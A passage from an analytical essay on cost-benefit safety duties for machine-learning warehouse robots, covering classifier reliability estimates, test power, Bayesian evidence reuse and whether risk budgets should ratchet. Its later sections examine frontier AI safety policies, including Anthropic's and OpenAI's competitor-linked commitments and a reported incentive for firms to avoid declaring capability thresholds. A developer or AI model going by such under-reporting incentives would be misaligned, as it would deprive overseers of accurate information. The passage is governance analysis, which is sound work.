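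*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on knowing where a system fails and how often it meets those situations. The method applies to classifiers, such as software that decides whether a camera image contains a person, so the warehouse company could use it for the robot's vision but not directly for its steering.

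The method divides all possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct answer. For each cell i, the team estimates Op_i, the probability that the next input in real use will fall there, and λ_i, the probability that the classifier will get an input from that cell wrong. The overall failure rate is then

λ = Σ_i Op_i λ_i

The team estimates the Op_i values by smoothing data collected in use, and the λ_i values by giving the classifier random inputs from each cell. If a cell contains collected examples with different correct answers, the team assumes that the classifier always fails there. The team then combines the uncertainty in all these estimates into an upper bound on the true failure rate, at a chosen level of confidence.

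In the main example, the classifier labels points on a square that the team divided into 62,500 cells. Checking a cell takes 0.04 seconds, so checking them all takes about 42 minutes. The estimated failure rate is 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence.

That bound is too narrow to trust. Dong and colleagues list 0.000004 as the variance of the estimate, which would put the bound at about 0.88%. The published bound fits only if that figure is a standard deviation. The classifier also misclassified 1.8% of ordinary test points, nearly four times the estimated rate. One possible reason is that when a cell contains no collected examples, the method treats the classifier's most common answer as correct. A cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong would then appear to have no errors. The method rests on seven such assumptions, including that the data represent real use and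 that errors in different cells are independent. The bound doesn't allow for any of them being false.

Photographs have too many possible cells to check them all, so the team compresses the images, estimates how common each kind is, and tests a sample of cells. On a standard set of small photographs, testing each cell takes about 6.7 seconds, so 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours.

Dong and colleagues also provide a safety case template in which the failure rate supports a claim about the whole system. The developer sets a tolerable rate for each accident, then works backwards through a fault tree to get a target for the classifier. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. If the classifier misses its target, the developer retrains and reassesses it.

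The team suggests several principles for setting the system's target, including ALARP and the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The team also calls comparison with average human performance a promising approach for many learned systems. As with AMLAS, a developer who follows the template can stop when the classifier meets its target.

Even so, the company could use the cells to assess a small further improvement. The Op_i values describe the warehouse, so they stay the same when the company retrains the classifier. It can test both versions in the same cells and add up the changes in λ_i, each weighted by Op_i. This would give an estimate of the reduction without waiting for 70 contacts, though the estimate would depend on the same assumptions.

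### No credit without proof

A developer who accepts this arithmetic might argue that a reduction nobody has demonstrated has no value in the appraisal, so the company need not pay for it. The duty weighs sacrifice against benefit, and a benefit that can't be distinguished from zero can't outweigh any sacrifice. Otherwise a reviewer could demand one untested adjustment after another. Changes to a trained policy can also do harm. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated homes, a robot with more training caused three times as much harm per episode when it fetched objects.

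The best reply is that a test can miss a benefit that is large enough to matter. Over three years, the company's 100 robots would work 600,000 hours and cause about 600 contacts at a rate of 0.001 an hour. Halving the rate would prevent about 300 contacts. At about £500 each and a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to £450,000 to prevent them. But a test of 10,000 hours per version would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time, so under the developer's rule the company could escape the duty by running small tests.

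The company has the burden of proving gross disproportion, and a test that could not have detected the reduction doesn't prove it. HSE's risk assessment procedures likewise do not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, though they accept that a continued absence after a thorough search may be informative.

A large test that finds little improvement is therefore a better defence. Suppose the company runs each policy for 100,000 hours and records 100 contacts with the old one and 98 with the new one. Its best estimate is that the new policy would prevent 12 contacts over the fleet's working life, which would justify spending about £18,000. The upper end of the usual 95% range is about 178 contacts, which would justify £266,000. The company can refuse the new policy if it costs more than £266,000, but the test doesn't settle the question if it costs between £18,000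 and £266,000. HSE expects this kind of sensitivity analysis especially when a firm uses cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure.

### Adopting a measure for its causal reason

Someone more cautious might say that the company must adopt any cheap measure with a sound causal reason behind it, without waiting for statistical proof. Companies aren't expected to run a randomised trial before fitting a guard rail. Similarly, a slower robot stops in a shorter distance and hits people less hard, however few contacts the company has recorded.

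HSE often reasons this way. In 1993 it studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, an annual street fair in north-west London that draws about 50,000 people. Its staff watched the fair being set up, run and dismantled, compared it with codes of practice, and ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". They found that simple changes to the layout and organisation could remove some hazards, such as people dismantling rides while the crowds were still there. The local authority, emergency services and showmen adopted a series of measures without waiting for enough crush injuries to establish the risk statistically, and HSE found significant improvements the next year.

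HSE's policy also accepts causal reasoning as grounds for applying the precautionary principle. HSE needs a good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, which can be a "plausible causal hypothesis" or a similarity to something already known to be dangerous. As uncertainty grows, HSE moves towards stricter measures, particularly if the harm would be irreversible.

But HSE's policy is about uncertain harm, whereas the company already knows that a robot can injure a picker and is unsure whether one more night of training would help. The United Nations definition that HSE quotes rules out using scientific uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures, and a measure that does nothing isn't cost-effective at any price. A measure with a plausible rationale can also increase risk. Zongo and Wei's drone filter had a clear rationale, but near-collisions rose slightly when the drones' position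 data were accurate.

The argument from causes is therefore strongest for measures that act through simple physics, such as a lower speed limit or a wider margin on an open floor. The company can estimate their benefit from the stopping distance and adopt them once it has checked for side effects, such as blocked aisles. Retraining changes the policy in ways that nobody can trace in advance, so a causal reason for it needs support from tests. A safety filter falls between the two, because its guarantee holds only as far as its model is accurate.

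### Counting the cost of proof as sacrifice

A developer might instead accept the duty but count the cost of evidence as part of the sacrifice. An extra night of training that costs £200 would then count as a £200,000 measure if the company needed a £199,800 trial to show that it worked. This approach has some support in *Edwards*, where Lord Justice Asquith counted time and trouble as well as money. It also reflects how developers work, since responsible companies test a new policy before sending it to a whole fleet.

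Proving that a measure reduces risk is separate from implementing it. HSE counts only the costs that are "necessary and sufficient" to implement a measure, and its checklist of costs does not mention testing. HSE also points out that inspecting a critical component more often may reduce uncertainty about when it will fail, but makes failure less likely only if somebody acts on the result.

Counting the cost of proof would also weaken the duty most for the rarest harms. If one injury is ten times rarer than another, proving that a measure halves its rate takes ten times as many trials, and the measure prevents a tenth as many injuries, so the cost of proof per injury prevented is a hundred times higher. Rare injuries are often the severe ones, so a company could refuse a cheap measure against a fatal accident because the accident was too rare to study.

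The developer's argument is stronger if it covers only the tests needed to release a change safely. The company can't responsibly install a new policy without checking that it isn't more dangerous, so that check is necessary to implement the measure. It also takes far fewer trials than proving an improvement. If the new policy has halved a contact rate of 1 in 1,000, about 5,200 trials per version will usually be enough to rule out that it has doubled the rate, compared with 47,000 to show that it is better. The smaller figure is rough because it rests on only about eight contacts.

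The company should therefore count the release check as part of the sacrifice, but not a trial whose only purpose is to prove that the change was worthwhile. It can estimate the benefit from the best evidence available, such as its own curve of contacts against training.

### Reusing evidence after an update

Once the company retrains its policy, the hours it recorded with the old one no longer describe the policy in use. Its 100 robots log about 4,000 hours a week, so they would need about 12 weeks on a single version to reach the 47,000 in the table. If the company released a new version every week, the fleet might become safer, but the company could not say how safe it was.

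Bayesian methods can carry some evidence over. An assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as test results arrive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes the past behaviour of similar software among the evidence that can shape the starting belief. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with them. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this could reduce the testing an autonomous vehicle needs to a feasible amount if the assessor is already fairly confident in the vehicle.

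An assessor can't simply transfer the belief about the old policy to the new one, even if the new one is certainly safer. Suppose the company thinks its old policy's contact rate is equally likely to be one per million hours or one per 100 hours. Retraining has certainly improved the worse case, so the new policy's rate is either one per million hours or one per 10,000 hours. Each policy then runs for 1,000 hours without a contact.

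For the old policy, this almost rules out the worse case, because a rate of 1 in 100 would nearly always have produced a contact by then. The expected rate falls to about 1.4 in a million. But a policy with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would go 1,000 hours without a contact 90% of the time, so the new policy's expected rate is still about 48 in a million. If the company used its starting belief about the old policy for the new one, thinking this was cautious, it would understate the risk by a factor of more than thirty.

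Bloomfield and colleagues also mention software reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the decline in failures over time and may support confidence in a new version. The curve could be misleading for a learned policy, because retraining can erase a skill that earlier versions had.

The company can also limit the danger while it gathers new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys a vehicle in stages. At each stage, the developer uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. This bound rises as the vehicle accumulates safe operation. The warehouse company might put a new policy on two robots during a quiet shift, then in one warehouse, then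 across the fleet.

The company could also release improvements together. Ten changes that each cut contacts by 7% would together cut them by about half. If contacts occur in 1 in 1,000 trials, testing one of these changes alone would take about 3.1 million trials per version, while testing all ten together would take about 44,000. The combined test could hide a change that made the policy worse, so the company should also check each change in the simulated situations where it is most likely to do harm.

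## Whether budgets should tighten as methods improve

Appraisals go out of date as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Suppose the warehouse company has trained its policy for seven runs, set a cost budget and recorded why it rejected every further measure. A year later, computing costs half as much, and a university group has published an algorithm that halves the number of unsafe events in a simulator. The company could leave the budget alone, since its robots are no more dangerous than before. Or it could adopt a ratchet, lowering the budget whenever methods improve and never raising it.

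### How existing standards move

HSE tells its inspectors that good practice may change for several reasons. New technology may control a risk better, or controls may become cheaper. Management practices may change. People may also learn more about the hazard, or stop accepting the risk that the old practice left. The first two affect trained policies most.

The standard rises fastest for new equipment. In its design guidance, HSE expects a new installation to be no riskier than the best existing practice for comparable functions. If some firms do better than the accepted standard, inspectors may reasonably ask the others whether the higher standard has in effect become good practice. A competitor's robot that collides half as often as usual could be best practice in 2026 and the starting point for new designs a few years later.

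Owners of existing equipment also have to compare it with current good practice, but they only have to adopt what is reasonably practicable. When a standards body tightens a code, the owner should check whether the equipment can meet the new version. If an upgrade would cost too much, HSE suggests partial solutions or alternative measures. For example, if a robot's processor can't run the new policy, the owner might lower its top speed instead. An old robot may therefore lawfully remain riskier than a new one.

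HSE also lets firms relax their controls when circumstances change. If the company closes an aisle to people, it can let the robots drive faster there. The case is harder if the company wants to drop a safeguard because it costs more to run than expected. The company would then compare the money saved with the risk added, which safety engineers call a reverse ALARP argument. HSE doesn't normally accept less protection than current good practice would give, so the argument usually fails if the safeguard has since become good practice.

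The EU's AI Act also refers to standards that change over time. Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Under Article 9(5), as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". These duties will apply from December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

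Taken literally, "technically feasible" ignores expense. Another training run is always feasible, so every improvement in methods would extend the duty. The Commission's original draft was even stricter, asking developers to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and argued for considering reasonableness, costs and benefits. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's terms "state-of-the-art" and "acceptable residual risk" to ALARP. If courts adopt that reading, expense will limit the European duty much as it limits the British one. The standard also changes more slowly than the methods do, because an algorithm published last month would rarely count as "generally acknowledged".

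The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. This protects owners from a rising standard, but it could also discourage improvements. If retraining counted as a significant change, a developer could avoid the new duties by not retraining an old policy.

Environmental law raises standards in a more organised way. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, large plants such as steelworks must use the best available techniques. A technique is "available" only if industry has developed it on a scale that makes it economically and technically viable in that sector, so a laboratory result is not enough. The Commission publishes reference documents on what these techniques achieve and aims to revise each one within eight years. Regulators then have four years to update the permits of existing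 plants. They may allow higher emissions if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make compliance disproportionately expensive.

Eight years would be too slow for machine learning, but robot makers have no equivalent process. Nobody is responsible for deciding when a safe-learning algorithm works well enough outside the laboratory that every developer should have to use it or justify not using it.

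### The argument for a ratchet

Supporters of a ratchet can argue that the cost budget d should fall as methods improve, because what is reasonably practicable depends on the methods available, and methods for training safe policies keep improving. They can add that sending a new policy to every robot costs a developer almost nothing, so the usual excuse for keeping old equipment, that replacing it is expensive, doesn't apply.

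HSE's guidance supports the first premise, but a company can't use a method straight from a paper. Engineers have to reproduce the result, adapt the method to the robot and check that it works, and the company can count that effort as sacrifice. The law also allows companies some time to do this, as it did for ordinary employers in *Baker*.

The second premise rests largely on benchmarks, and gains on a benchmark may not transfer to a warehouse. SafeVLA, for example, greatly reduced harm in its developers' simulated homes but still failed often in Tayal and Nambi's tests. Researchers also tend to tune a new method on the same tasks they use to report its results, which makes it look better than it is.

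Cheaper computing is a more dependable improvement than a better algorithm. If the price of computing halves, the company can buy its existing training for half as much and predict the effect from its own curve of injuries against runs. A new algorithm needs a trial on the company's own robots first.

The company can appraise that trial as an option. Suppose it would cost £30,000 and has a one-in-four chance of showing that the new algorithm halves the injuries left after seven runs. Without the new algorithm, the fleet would cause about 2.27 injuries over a three-year working life, so halving them would prevent about 1.13, worth £113,000. The expected benefit is a quarter of that, about £28,000, which is nearly the cost of the trial. At a disproportion factor of 3, the company should run the trial if the algorithm would then be cheap to adopt. Section 6 of the 1974 Act also supports running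 the trial, because it requires designers and manufacturers of articles for use at work to carry out, or arrange for, any necessary research into reducing their risks.

The third premise is true of sending the file, but the company also has to check the new policy, because retraining can introduce faults. HSE expects firms to weigh the risk of installing a measure against its benefit, and for an update that includes the risk of new faults.

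Suppose one update in ten has a fault that makes contacts ten times as frequent until the company withdraws it. A fleet whose policy has had seven runs causes about 0.76 injuries a year, so the fault would add 0.13 injuries a week. An eighth run would prevent only about 0.1 injuries over two years. If the company takes more than about seven weeks to notice a faulty update, the expected harm from a fault exceeds the benefit of the extra run. A staged release would greatly reduce this risk.

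### Cheaper training for new and old fleets

The marginal rule shows how much difference a fall in price makes. In the company's example, a fleet causes 2/√x injuries a year after x training runs, and each injury prevented is worth £100,000. If the fleet has T years left, a run costs p pounds and the disproportion factor is F, the company stops at

x* = (100,000 · F · T / p)^(2/3)

With a factor of 3, three years of work ahead and a price of £50,000, this gives the 6.9 runs found earlier. At half the price, a new fleet needs 10.9 runs, and a fleet released a year ago needs 8.3 because it has only two years of work left.

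Because T and p appear only as a ratio, ageing can cancel out a fall in price. If the price has halved by the time a fleet is halfway through its three-year life, the fleet needs no more training than it did at release. The developer owes an old fleet more training only if the price has fallen faster than the fleet's remaining life.

Re-verification, which means testing the changed policy again before release, further raises the cost of more training for an old fleet. A new fleet needs those tests anyway, so they don't count as an extra cost. The next table gives the whole number of runs the company has to reach. Every released fleet starts with seven runs.

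| Fleet | Price per run | Extra re-verification cost | Runs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 3 years ahead | £50,000 | none | 7 |
| New, 3 years ahead | £25,000 | none | 11 |
| Released, 2 years left | £25,000 | none | 8 |
| Released, 2 years left | £25,000 | £20,000 | 7 |
| Released, 2 years left | £15,000 | £20,000 | 12 |
| Released, 1 year left | £15,000 | none | 7 |

Moving the released fleet from seven runs to eight would cost £45,000, including £20,000 for re-verification, and prevent injuries worth £9,800, a ratio of 4.6. Adding several runs at once spreads the re-verification cost, but even the best bundle, which goes to ten runs, would cost £95,000, nearly four times its £24,700 benefit. An extra run would pass only if re-verification cost less than about £4,300.

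If the price of a run fell to £15,000, the company would have to go straight from seven runs to 12. An old fleet should therefore get occasional large updates rather than a small one after each price drop. A company that rejects an update this year has to reconsider it when prices have fallen further, because the same tests may then be worth paying for.

The result changes if the company is also building a new fleet with the same sensors and task. It already has to train a policy for 11 runs for the new robots. Sending that policy to the old fleet costs only the £20,000 of re-verification and prevents injuries valued at £30,600, so the company has to do it. If the company considers both fleets before training starts, each run protects both, and the number of runs required rises to 15. The low cost of copying therefore supports the ratchet argument much more when a developer keeps selling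 new robots of the same kind than when the old fleet is the only one left.

### Why a better method may not mean a lower budget

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the company must consider new measures, not that each one will lower d.

Suppose the robots give up 0.0002/d deliveries an hour to stay within a budget of d contacts an hour. This fits the earlier example, where tightening the budget from 0.001 cost about 200 deliveries for each contact avoided. The company has to give up as many as 3,000 deliveries, worth £1,500, to avoid one contact. It should therefore tighten the budget until

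0.0002 / d² = 3,000

which gives a budget of about 26 contacts in 100,000 hours.

If a better algorithm halves the deliveries lost at every budget, the stopping point falls 29%, to 18 contacts in 100,000 hours. If the algorithm instead plans faster routes and adds the same number of deliveries at every budget, avoiding a contact still means losing as many deliveries as before, so the stopping point doesn't change. An algorithm that makes the robots 20% more productive, including in risky situations, raises the stopping point to 28, because avoiding each contact then means losing 20% more deliveries.

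An improvement can also reduce injuries without reducing contacts. If a padded bumper halves the harm from each contact, avoiding a contact is worth half as much, and the stopping point rises from 26 to 37 contacts in 100,000 hours. Injuries would still fall by 29%, because 37 contacts at half the harm cause as much harm as 18 did before. A ratchet on d would count the first algorithm's improvement but not the bumper's, although both make the warehouse equally safe.

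The company isn't entitled to loosen its budget as soon as the formula gives a higher number. With the more productive robots, keeping the budget at 26 would cost £1,800 for each contact avoided, against a limit of £1,500. The gap is well within HSE's allowance for errors in the estimates. The company should fit the bumper and keep the old budget unless the sacrifice is clearly excessive.

### Why firms may hide improvements

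A ratchet also affects how firms behave. In centrally planned economies, planners often based next year's target on this year's output. A factory that did well got a bonus and a harder target, so managers learned to hold back output. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this ratchet effect in 1980.

In his model, a firm earns a bonus b for each unit by which it beats its target, and every year the target moves by a share s of the gap between performance and target. An extra unit this year earns b, but it raises next year's target by s, the following year's by s(1 − s), and so on. With an interest rate i, the future bonuses lost are worth b · s/(i + s) today. The firm's real reward for the extra unit is therefore

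b · i / (i + s)

At a 10% interest rate, a firm whose target tightens by half of each improvement keeps a sixth of the bonus. If the target tightens by the whole improvement, the firm keeps an eleventh.

The robot company's bonus is the extra deliveries that a better method allows within the same budget. If a regulator tightened the company's budget after each success, the company would gain little from finding better methods and might prefer not to publish them. It could even avoid experiments, since a test that shows a cheap improvement also creates a duty to consider it. Lord Mance had a related worry in *Baker* about penalising the two more cautious employers.

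The effect is weaker if the standard follows the whole industry. Suppose ten equally large firms share a target that moves by half of any change in their average performance. One firm's improvement then moves the target by only a twentieth as much, and the firm keeps two-thirds of its bonus. But firms may still agree to hold back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler that covered the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers could clean the exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on this. The case was about competition law, but such an agreement also keeps regulators from seeing how much cleaner the cars could be.

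Something similar can happen when a company sets rules for itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, replaced its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that its models had reached higher capability thresholds, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The argument calls for some caution because Anthropic had an interest in loosening its own commitments. But the incentive is real, and it applies to any rule under which a firm's own findings trigger additional requirements.

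A regulator can reduce the problem by basing the standard on independent tests and by giving firms time to profit from an improvement before everyone has to match it. The burden of proof in British law is already a partial remedy because it disadvantages a company that avoids experiments.

### Four rules for a cost budget

The company could keep its budget fixed for the life of the fleet or review it on set dates. It could also hold the price of risk constant and let the budget rise or fall. Or it could let the budget fall but never rise.

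Suppose the company starts with a budget of 26 contacts per 100,000 hours and will spend at most £1,500 to avoid one more contact. First, a better algorithm halves the deliveries lost at each budget. Later, a customer narrows the aisles, which quadruples the lost deliveries. The next table shows each budget in contacts per 100,000 hours and the cost of avoiding one more contact.

| Rule | After the better algorithm | After the narrower aisles |
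|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 26; £750 | 26; £3,000 |
| Constant price of risk | 18; £1,500 | 37; £1,500 |
| One-way tightening | 18; £1,500 | 18; £6,000 |

A scheduled review follows the fixed budget until the review date, then moves to whatever the review finds.

A fixed budget is easy to write into a contract and check. It also lets the developer keep the full benefit of any improvement, which avoids the ratchet effect. But keeping the budget fixed after the better algorithm arrives breaches the duty, because the company could then avoid further contacts for £750 each, and the duty requires it to spend up to £1,500 on each. The rule is defensible mainly for a fleet near the end of its life, where new training would fail the test anyway.

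Holding the price constant matches the marginal rule most closely, but it requires good estimates, and an inspector can't check it by counting contacts alone. It also lets the budget rise from 18 to 37 because a customer moved some shelves. Pickers in the narrower aisles would face twice as many contacts, and they could reasonably ask why nobody kept the robots out while they worked. A constant price therefore needs a fixed ceiling on the risk to any one worker, and any relevant good practice still applies as a minimum.

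One-way tightening gives the pickers a simple promise and stops a company from loosening its standards through a series of convenient estimates. In the example, though, it requires the company to spend £6,000 to avoid a contact worth £500 on average, a ratio of 12, which is four times the disproportion factor. It also makes mistakes permanent. If an error in its simulator led the company to set the budget at 18, the company could never raise it, and would be wary of lowering it next time.

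The US Clean Water Act is an example of a one-way rule with exceptions. A factory's renewed discharge permit generally can't contain weaker limits than the old one. Regulators may loosen a limit if the factory has changed substantially, new information has emerged, the old permit contained a technical mistake, or events outside the operator's control make the limit unreachable.

The company could make an allowance for error like HSE's when it sets the robots' budget. It would tighten the budget when avoiding another contact costs no more than three times its value. It would loosen the budget only when the cost exceeds nine times the value, so that the cost is still more than three times the value if the estimates are wrong by a factor of 3. In the narrower aisles, the company could then raise the budget from 18 to about 21, well short of 37. Small errors and temporary price changes would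 not push the budget up and down, because loosening it needs stronger evidence than tightening it.

The company should repeat the appraisal before it designs a new fleet, because a fleet released with seven runs when 11 were reasonably practicable will cause about 0.46 more injuries over three years, and preventing them with a later update may cost too much. It should also do so whenever it has to retest the robots for another reason, because an improvement can then share the cost of those tests. A large fall in computing prices, a revised standard or a serious accident should prompt a review at any time. Otherwise, an annual review is reasonable.

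### Standards tied to competitors

A budget can also follow what rival firms do, which may tighten or loosen it. Developers of frontier AI have written rules of this kind. These rules address catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so their safeguards are hard to compare with a collision rate. But the structure of the rules is directly relevant to the ratchet.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this promise with commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, says the old policy was always open to revision, but the company had let people think it was binding itself to pause on its own. The old promise therefore looked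 harder to reverse than it was.

The latest version found, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

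Its appendix on competitors covers three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development or deployment until it can. That obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress would loosen the requirement without making Anthropic's own model any safer.

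Another commitment applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

The remaining clause, "general upleveling", only raises the standard. It applies when a competitor has introduced a mitigation that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to meet or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay anything. This resembles HSE's view that one firm's best practice can become good practice for others. But Anthropic compares its cost with the competitor's, whereas British law compares it with the risk removed. A mitigation that would cost Anthropic three times what a rival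 paid could fall outside the clause even if it removed a great deal of risk. A useful mitigation that no competitor has adopted would also fall outside it.

It is unclear whether the first two clauses now apply. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. In the safety documentation for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic says that model probably hasn't met the threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed it. Even if Anthropic counts as having a highly capable model, the first clause requires clear evidence that it is well ahead, and the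 second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, but firms seldom know that much about one another.

Competition may also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a rival's safer practices because recruits, customers and journalists prefer them. His main evidence is his own experience of asking new staff to tell the firms they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. He accepts that commercial pressure can also lower standards, and he does not measure which effect is stronger.

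Anthropic has since done more than its policy clearly requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November, says that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Both steps are voluntary, and the policy would let Anthropic reverse them.

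OpenAI's rule more clearly allowed for looser requirements. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included announcing the change publicly and not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

The warehouse company could not use such a clause as a defence, even if every rival removed its safety filters, because common practice does not determine what the duty requires. HSE also confines the assessment to risks that the duty-holder can control or mitigate through its own undertaking. This excludes contacts caused by another company's robot, so the company could not rely on the argument that customers would buy a more dangerous robot if its own became slower and more expensive.
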